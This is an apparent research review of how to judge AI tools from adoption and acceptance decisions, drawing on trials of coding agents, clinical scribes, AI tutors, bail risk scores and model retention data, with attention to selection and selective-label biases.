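METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole programming tasks. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimated cut was 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

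METR considers these data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers who would have taken part for more money.

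Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that are going badly, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Other developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken.

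A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks they don't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten jobs, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI saves nothing on six of them and half an hour on each of the other four. The developer submits only the first six to the trial because the other four would be miserable to do without AI. However carefully METR runs the trial, it will measure a saving of 0%. With AI, all ten jobs would take 6 + 4 × 0.5 = 8 hours instead of 10, so the true saving is 20%.

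In general, if w is the share of the work that developers withhold, measured in hours without AI, then

true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted work + w × saving on withheld work.

The trial can estimate only the first saving. The second is unknown, and the developers' reasons for withholding a task are only expectations. If they were wrong about the four jobs, and AI made each one 19% slower as in the first trial, the true figure would be a slowdown of about 8%.

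In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers reported withholding at least one task. That range can't be used as w in the formula, because the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of both developers and tasks. The new recruits' measured saving was 4%. If they withheld a fifth of their work and AI would have halved the time on it, the overall saving would be about 13%. If AI would have saved no time on the withheld work, the overall saving would be about 3%.

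A blogger who writes as TFD used METR's published data to check whether developers could at least tell which tasks would benefit from AI. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 6% time saving over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save an hour or more, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers could partly tell which tasks would benefit, which makes METR's worry more plausible. But TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a bigger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. TFD also made a rough correction, which raised the estimate to about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and had unusually large gains. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large savings and does not offer this figure as a best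 guess.

### Is refusing to work without AI a vote for it?

The developers who refused to take part spoiled METR's measurement, but their refusal is also an adoption decision, and an expensive one. The study paid participants $50 an hour to work on their own projects, so two hours of work earned $100 and included about one hour without AI. If a developer who would have done the same work anyway turns down this offer, avoiding that one hour and the nuisance of being in a study must be worth more than $100 to them. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, the same refusal would have implied more than $300. A refusal at the lower rate is therefore weaker evidence, and one cannot compare the number of refusals in the two studies as if only the tools had changed.

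The refusals show that many developers value AI a good deal, but it is less clear why. One told METR that doing too much work the old way was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. An Uber is both faster and less tiring than walking. An employer who pays by the hour benefits directly from the speed but only indirectly from the comfort, for example if staff stay in the job longer.

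The comparison with Uber also raises the issue of habit. A developer who has arranged their work around agents may have chosen different kinds of task and got out of practice at the rest. Losing the agent would then leave them worse off than before they adopted it. Similarly, someone who gave up cycling when they started taking taxis would hate to lose the taxis, partly because they no longer cycle.

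The refusals still have some value as evidence despite the first trial, which showed that developers can mistake a 19% loss for a 20% gain. A developer who expects a job to take two hours instead of twenty would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for AI to have saved no time, and errors of that size are easier to notice. Refusals seem to be good evidence that developers like working with AI, and moderate evidence that it saves time on the jobs they hold back. They are hardly evidence about the quality of the code. METR plans to try shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people stay away.

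### Two scribes with similar use

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then checks and edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to a control group that worked as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

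Physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla, in 33.5% of visits compared with 29.5%, but the estimated time savings were larger with Nabla. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing each note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX the cut was 1.7%, and the interval ran from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase.

A statistically significant result for one scribe but not the other does not prove that the products differ, since the two intervals overlap. The proper test compares the two scribes directly. The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports that physicians with Nabla spent 7.8% less time on notes than those with DAX, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%, which is on the edge of significance. Nabla probably did save more time, even though the two scribes were used at similar rates, but a second trial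 could easily find a smaller difference.

The two groups of physicians differed much less in what they reported themselves. On a stress and burnout scale with a 40-point range, the DAX group improved by 2.8 points and the Nabla group by 2.7, both relative to the control group. If physicians used the scribes because they found the day less draining, this would explain why use was equal, and use would be a fair indicator of relief but a poor one of time saved. However, these were secondary results from surveys, and everyone knew who had a scribe. The physicians had also volunteered through referrals from their leaders and department-wide emails, so many of them probably wanted one.

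In a trial at Duke, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteer clinicians used two scribes one after the other, in random order. Satisfaction rose by 2.5 points on a seven-point scale with product B and by 1.9 with product A. Product B also saved about three minutes more per day on notes, so the users' preference matched the measured time savings. The Duke and UCLA trials used different measures and perhaps different products, so the contrast between them is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that professionals judge a tool better when they can compare it with another. Most hospital staff can't make that comparison, because they only ever use the scribe their hospital bought.

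### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

The UCLA estimates are for the effect of offering physicians a scribe, and the physicians who were offered one left it off in about 70% of visits. A hospital may also want to know how much time the scribe saves when physicians use it. The hospital can calculate this from the effect of the offer, under certain assumptions.

Let p be the share of visits in which physicians with access use the scribe. Let d be the average change in note-writing time in those visits, and e the average change in their other visits. Then

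effect of the offer = p × d + (1 − p) × e.

If having access to the scribe makes no difference to the visits in which the physician leaves it off, e is zero, and so

d = effect of the offer / p.

The hospital's own account, UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, gives the times in seconds. With Nabla, the average note went from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group's notes also got quicker, by 18 seconds, so the offer of Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note. Dividing by 0.295 gives 78 seconds for each visit in which a physician used it. One can do the same with the percentages, and roughly with the ends of the intervals:

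| | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with the scribe in use | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in note time from the offer | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Implied change per visit in which physicians used it | −32% (−58 to −6) | −5% (−28 to +18) |

The last row is based on the assumption that the notes from those visits are about as long as the average note. If physicians reserve the scribe for long consultations, the percentage saving on those notes is smaller than the table suggests, but the 78-second figure doesn't change.

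The calculation assumes that the groups are comparable, which randomization ensures apart from chance differences. It also assumes that physicians in the control group had no scribe and that physicians in one group didn't affect those in another, for example by passing on tips about shorter notes. The riskiest assumption is that e is zero. Suppose physicians spent some of the time they saved on fuller notes for visits without the scribe, adding 10 seconds to each. To produce the same average, the scribe must then have saved 102 seconds per visit in which it was used. If they instead learned a shorter style from the scribe's drafts and wrote their other notes 10 seconds faster, the scribe saved only 54 seconds per visit in which it was used.

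Even if every assumption holds, 78 seconds is the saving in visits where physicians *chose* to use the scribe. A hospital that required it in every visit should not expect to save 78 seconds each time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how attending physicians at Stanford's emergency department decided case by case whether to switch the scribe on. A doctor might leave it off for a sprained ankle that needed only a two-line note, because there was little time to save. Comparing notes written with and without a scribe therefore also means comparing different kinds of visit. The calculation from the UCLA trial avoids this problem because it starts from whole groups of physicians and doesn't compare visits with the scribe to visits without it.

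### Do heavy users gain more because they use it more?

A much larger, non-randomized study of scribes, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. At four of the systems, eligible clinicians chose whether to have one. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* warns that clinicians who choose a scribe may differ fundamentally from those who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading.

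Rotenstein and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Per eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters' documentation time fell by 0.11 hours, from 2.68 before adoption to 2.57 afterwards. Other clinicians' time rose by 0.11 hours over a similar period, from 2.55 to 2.66. The difference between these changes is 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Adjusting for the individual clinician, the month and the number of visits gave an estimate of 16 minutes. Half of the unadjusted difference comes from the rise among non-adopters, so the result depends heavily on whether adopters would have had the same rise without a scribe. The two groups had mostly followed similar trends before adoption, which makes that more plausible.

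Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, and the other adopters saved 9.8. The obvious explanation is that people who use the scribe more get more out of it, and the numbers fit this fairly well. If the scribe saves the same amount of time in every visit where it is used, a group using it in 75% of visits would save three times as much as a group using it in 25%. The more frequent users actually saved 2.8 times as much as the other adopters. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rotenstein emphasises helping clinicians get comfortable with the technology so that they use it often and get its full benefits. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, so if this explanation is right, hospitals could be saving much more time.

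The same pattern would appear if doctors who benefit more from a scribe choose to use it more. Suppose it saves some doctors two minutes each time they use it, and saves others, who type fast or write short notes, half a minute. The first group uses it in 80% of visits and the second in 20%, so over ten visits a doctor in the first group saves 16 minutes and a doctor in the second saves one. If the hospital persuades the second group to use the scribe in 80% of visits too, each of those doctors will save four minutes over ten visits, not 16.

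There are signs of selection in the data. Before they had a scribe, the future heavy users spent about 14 more minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than the other adopters and saw about three more patients a week, so they had more to gain. Comparing each clinician with their own past removes constant differences in workload, but not differences in how much the scribe helps. The similar earlier trends don't rule out selection either, because they describe adopters as a whole, and clinicians became heavy users only after trying the tool. The lighter group also includes 452 clinicians whose rate of use was unknown. If some of them were heavy users, the real gap is probably larger than the reported one.

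Selection and dose probably both contribute, and the study can't separate them. A trial could do so by randomly encouraging some adopters to use their scribe more often. Selection would better support using adoption as evidence of benefit, because it would mean that clinicians can tell whether the scribe helps them and use it accordingly. Heavy use would then be a good sign that a clinician benefits, though a poor guide to what a reluctant colleague would gain. If dose is the whole explanation, light use may just reflect a lack of training and shouldn't count against the product. A hospital's purchase is less closely tied to either effect, partly because revenue may also motivate it, as adopters each brought in an estimated $167 more a month from billed visits.

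### Tutors that schools adopt and students ignore

In education, the institution adopts the tool and the students decide whether to use it. The benefit is what the students learn, which neither they nor the institution can see directly. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) measured adoption, use and learning in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. They randomly chose certain grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and videos, in daily sessions for students who had fallen behind. The website came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades continued with their usual teaching, which often included other maths software.

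Pupils used the tutor little, although adoption was nominally complete. They had free access to it during compulsory lessons, and 96% messaged it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and many of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions. When Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, use did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen pupil who wants a good tutor, but that most pupils "don't use it that way".

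Scores still rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil in the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Earlier research predicts roughly the same gain from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy *without* an AI tutor. The programme as a whole seems to have worked, but the scores can be explained without any contribution from the tutor. A district could reasonably renew its contract because of these results, since the exercises seem to help, but an evaluator could easily mistake the renewal for evidence that the AI tutor helped.

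The trial also shows how the offered-versus-used calculation can go wrong. In the second year, the effect of being assigned to the programme was 0.084 standard deviations. Only about 60% of the assigned pupils were still in the remedial sessions, because many had improved enough to leave. Dividing 0.084 by 0.6 gives 0.14 for those who took part. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose 0.14 as his reference figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But the calculation assumes that pupils get no lasting benefit once they leave the sessions. If they do benefit, Oreopoulos and Low describe 0.14 as an upper bound.

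The effect is also an effect of the sessions, not of the AI tutor. The programme gave pupils about 30 minutes of extra practice a week on the site whether or not they messaged the tutor, so the e in the formula is far from zero. Dividing the effect by 17%, the share of mistake sessions in which the median pupil messaged Khanmigo, would therefore give a meaningless figure of 0.49, larger than the effect of the best human tutoring programmes.

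Looking only at the pupils who stayed in the sessions could also mislead. Those who left did so because their scores had risen, so the programme was losing some of the pupils it had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept them in the analysis. When they looked only at pupils still in the sessions, the treated pupils had started out noticeably weaker than the controls. Any tool that solves a temporary problem could similarly have lower retention because satisfied users stop needing it.

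*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a university trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several subjects. When sections of the same course were compared, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students may have been using the tutor in place of the course materials, and the losses were larger among those who were the first in their family to go to university. Across all courses, participation fell by a similar amount, but the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and not significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the harm is uncertain because, with only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could have affected the result.

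Instructors' own decisions to bring AI into their courses may not provide the same evidence as a trial. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) doubts that such decisions generalise, because they are closely tied to the particular instructor, institution and course. For example, an enthusiastic teacher might get good results with a mediocre tool.

Instructors can nevertheless choose AI tools that help students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Their students learned more, as measured by supervised, in-person exams without AI. Course activity records and course evaluations showed no change in engagement or satisfaction, respectively. A university that judged the tools only by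 these measures would have seen no reason to keep them.

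## Case-by-case acceptance checked against outcomes

Trials show whether a tool helps on average. Hospitals, courts and software projects also keep records of whether professionals accepted or rejected individual recommendations. An evaluator who wants to use these decisions as labels needs to know how often they are right, and some researchers have checked them against how the cases turned out. The most careful of these studies are about people judging older tools, such as drug warnings, hiring tests and risk scores. They are a reasonable guide to how professionals treat advice from a machine, but a poor guide to the quality of current AI.

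### Doctors who override drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the ordering software shows a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 such alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers then reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate.

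An evaluator who took each of those overrides as proof of a useless alert would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the heaviest overriders, so these rates may not hold for their colleagues. Because it contained only overrides, it also can't show how often prescribers gave up a good prescription because of a pointless warning.

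An override may not mean that the physician rejected the alert's advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave, in 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, they acted on more than half of the alerts. However, some physicians may just have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

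### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used a more objective outcome, how long new workers stayed. It studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The firms cared a lot about job length because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The test had some value: among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

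The researchers measured how far each manager departed from the test:

exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens and yellows not hired)] / the largest value possible for that pool.

For example, a manager with five green, three yellow and two red applicants has four jobs to fill, and hires three greens and one yellow. Two greens go unhired, so the numerator is 1 × 2 = 2. The worst possible choice, two reds and two yellows, would have given 2 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 22, so the exception rate is 2/22, or 9%. The average exception rate in the data was 22%.

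Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner, which suggests they were not overruling it only when they knew something it had missed. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with jobs about 6% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants rated red who were hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer and the yellows about 12% longer. The managers did not seem to be trading job length for speed, because exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour where firms recorded it.

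The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow after every green had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this explanation is less likely. The result is an average, though, so many individual exceptions may have been right.

### The selective labels problem

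Hoffman and colleagues needed these indirect comparisons because a firm doesn't learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision an evaluator wants to check also determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a risk tool that predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Six invented cases illustrate this problem.

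| Defendant | Tool recommends | Judge decides | Misconduct on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Release | No |
| B | Release | Release | No |
| C | Release | Release | Yes |
| D | Release | Detain | Unknown |
| E | Detain | Release | No |
| F | Detain | Detain | Unknown |

The judge overrode the tool twice. Releasing E was right, since E behaved well. Nobody can say whether detaining D was right, because we can't observe how D would have behaved if released.

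D's missing outcome is enough to make the comparison unreliable. The judge released four people, and one misbehaved, a rate of 25%. The tool would also have released four people (A, B, C and D), and its rate would have been 25% if D had behaved and 50% if not. An analyst who leaves D out gets a rate of about 33%, which is wrong either way.

A larger sample doesn't solve this, because judges don't detain people at random. Perhaps the judge knew that D had threatened a witness, but the tool's data didn't include the threat. Defendants like D would then be riskier than their scores suggest, and leaving out thousands of them would make the tool look better than it is.

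Jon Kleinberg and co-authors got around this problem in a 2018 study of bail by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. For example, two judges might each hear 100 cases, assigned as if by lottery, so that their defendants are alike apart from chance. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 (20%) misbehave, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 (17.5%) misbehave.

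The analyst now ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by an algorithm's risk score and removes the ten with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had detained them. If eight of those ten misbehaved, ten misbehaving defendants are left among 80, or 12.5%, and the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. If only two of the ten misbehaved, the rate would be 20% and the strict judge would have done better. Every outcome in the calculation is on record because the analyst only moves people from release to detention. The method can't test an algorithm's decision to release someone whom even the lenient judge detained, because there is no record of how that person would have behaved if released.

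### Judges who depart from a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked what happens when judges overrule a tool's advice on whether to release or detain defendants. They used 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The tool was a simple points system based on things like age and prior convictions. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

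To estimate what would have happened under the tool, they extended the leniency idea. Imagine that among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, an estimate for the whole group that includes the people real judges detained. The researchers repeated this at many cutoffs and computed, for each judge,

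Δ = the judge's misconduct rate − the tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Judges may overrule the tool simply because they believe the court should release more people. With the release rate held equal, this difference in values leaves Δ at zero, and a positive Δ means that the judge is worse than the tool at predicting who will misbehave.

On average, Δ was +2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase in misconduct. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These results depend on the random assignment of cases. Without it, one could only bound the share of judges who do worse than the tool between 0% and 98%, by assuming either that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

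Keeping only the good judges' labels is difficult because the good judges are hard to pick out. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts the tool ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones were good.

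Evidence from bail decisions is not encouraging for the argument that professionals can be trusted because they answer for their mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards the judges returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct had barely changed. Following the tool may have been easier to defend than ignoring it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. If so, acceptance partly reflects how well a tool protects professionals from blame.

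### What a merge adds to a passed test

Coding agents are a well-documented example of current AI. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone merges into the project or rejects. Automatic tests have usually run before that decision, so researchers can examine what human judgment adds to the test results.

METR (2026), the review of test-passing code described at the start of this report, also recorded why maintainers rejected changes. Many complaints were about style or project standards, but maintainers also found that some changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. When maintainers' acceptance rates are scaled so that human-written changes score 100%, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

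Maintainers can be fussy. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though they rated them on average 90% of the way to being mergeable. So METR tried a softer standard, counting a change as acceptable if it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness can't explain most of the gap between the two.

A merge's value as evidence depends on how carefully the maintainer reviewed the change. Suppose half of the changes that pass the tests are good. If a careful maintainer merges 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, a merged change has an 80% chance of being good. If a hurried maintainer merges everything that passes, the chance is still 50%, because the merge adds no information beyond the test result.

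### Merge rates and what happened afterwards

Most data on merging come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by five agents and closed 21.6% without merging. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives merge rates by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides counts for 9,428 closed pull requests in Python projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and looked for reverts, which undo earlier changes.

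| Agent | Merged, all languages | Merged, Python projects | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% | 12.5% |

The data are mostly from 2025, so the table doesn't show which agent is best today, but it does offer some support for adoption labels. Codex had the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate, and the two agents with the lowest merge rates across all languages had the highest revert rates. Projects reverted 11.5% of human-written changes, and only Codex and Devin differed reliably from that rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by humans, and found the agents' changes about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. The people who merged agents' code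 do not seem to have accepted an unusual amount of bad work.

But merge rates are an unreliable way to rank the agents. Copilot is last in one column and third in the other, partly because many of its pull requests were still open when the larger dataset was collected, whereas the Python sample excludes open pull requests. The mix of tasks also affects the rates, since projects merged 71% of Devin's documentation changes but only 35% of its performance fixes.

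It also matters who merges the work. *Merged, Not Measured*, the study of performance fixes, found that the person who had set Codex to work also merged the result in 81% of merged cases. Where it is known who merged Copilot's and Devin's work, it was always someone other than the agent's own account. Someone who runs an agent privately can probably discard bad attempts before anyone counts them. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that attributes of the submitter dominated merge outcomes across 40,214 pull requests.

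Reverts also have a selective labels problem, because a project can't revert a change it never merged. *Merged, Not Measured* avoided this by running both merged and rejected fixes. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised speed-up, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Of 23 rejected fixes, six fully delivered the claimed improvement and four partly did. Merged fixes fully delivered more often than rejected ones, at 60% against 26%, but the researchers warn against concluding that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad, because they chose and measured the two groups differently. The merged group alone shows that a merge is weak evidence of a speed-up.

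*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a code analysis tool to check 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and concluded that merging does not reliably reflect code quality.

Raw merge rates can even be higher for worse work. A software test is useful only if it checks the actual result against the expected one, and *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that 80.2% of the test changes written by agents did so weakly or not at all. Projects merged 72.6% of pull requests with weak checks and 59.7% of those with strong ones. Strong checks tended to come with bigger changes to more popular projects, which reviewers examine more closely. After adjustment for these and other differences, the odds of a merge were 1.28 times as high with strong checks as with weak ones.

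### Merging in haste

The median time to a decision on a Codex pull request was less than an hour. A quick decision can still be a careful one, since a good maintainer can judge a three-line fix in a minute. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev, and only AI agents reviewed many of the rest. Its counts imply that a human took part in the recorded review of about 16% of the agents' pull requests. Maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by a human with AI had no outside review or comment.

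*Merged, Not Measured* describes an accepted fix that didn't work as intended. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, had Codex write a 19-line change to store sound-frequency data so that zooming in wouldn't require recomputing it. The owner merged the pull request four minutes after opening it, without comment. The new code compared incoming audio with a stored copy but never saved that copy, so the program kept recomputing the data for decoded audio.

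*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined changes to the scripts that assemble software. Most merges came immediately after the automated checks passed, often with no comment beyond "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). These resemble the hurried maintainer's merges, which add no evidence beyond the tests.

Reviewers who engage seem to work harder on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. An evaluator would therefore benefit from separating merges that followed a real discussion from those that didn't. Henley recommends tracking what users do with a suggestion after they accept it, since code that someone keeps for a while was probably good.

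### Automation bias and clinicians' use of language models

Professionals may also be swayed even when they look carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

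These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly a radiologist's agreement supports an AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers agreed with about 80% of the correct suggestions and, if every wrong rating came from following the machine, with up to 80% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 1, which would make their agreement no evidence that a suggestion was correct. For the very experienced readers, the ratio would be at least 82.3/54.5, or about 1.5. Even their agreement was weaker evidence than one might expect, though the setting was artificial, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients or with a system they had seen fail.

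Clinicians have both made too little use of language models and been misled by them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access must have ignored good advice or failed to get it from the model, so their rejections would have been poor evidence against it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The physicians who gain most from advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is bad.

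The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a primary care provider in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and, according to OpenAI, alerts them only when there might be an error. OpenAI and Penda studied 39,849 visits and reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians surveyed said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. These results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

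A later randomized trial of more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics tested whether the tool helped patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions and notes but no significant difference in short-term patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The clinicians were apparently right that the tool improved their work, but its effect on their patients remains uncertain.

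NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one acceptance that was clearly right. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If a clinician dismissed such a prompt and sent the baby home, the clinic might never learn whether the prompt was right.

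## Retention and switching in the market for AI models

A customer who keeps paying for an AI model month after month is judging the model as a whole, whereas a maintainer who merges a change is judging one piece of work. The companies that sell access to models have records of millions of these customer decisions. Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single interface. Developers can try a rival model by changing the model's name in a request, so leaving a model that disappoints them should be unusually easy.

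### Who is still active in month five

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and sellers charge for them by the million. The data show which model each request went to, when, and at what cost, but not what it said. For each model, the researchers grouped users by the month in which they started and worked out

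retention in month k = users in the group who are active in month k / all users in the group.

If 1,000 people start using a model in May and 400 of them use it in October, retention in month five is 40%. Someone who stops for a month and comes back counts again, so the figure can rise over time. Users count equally however much they use the model, so a developer who moves most of their work to a rival but still sends the old model a few requests counts as retained. Retention is also calculated separately for each model, so a developer who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counts as lost, even though Anthropic has kept the customer.

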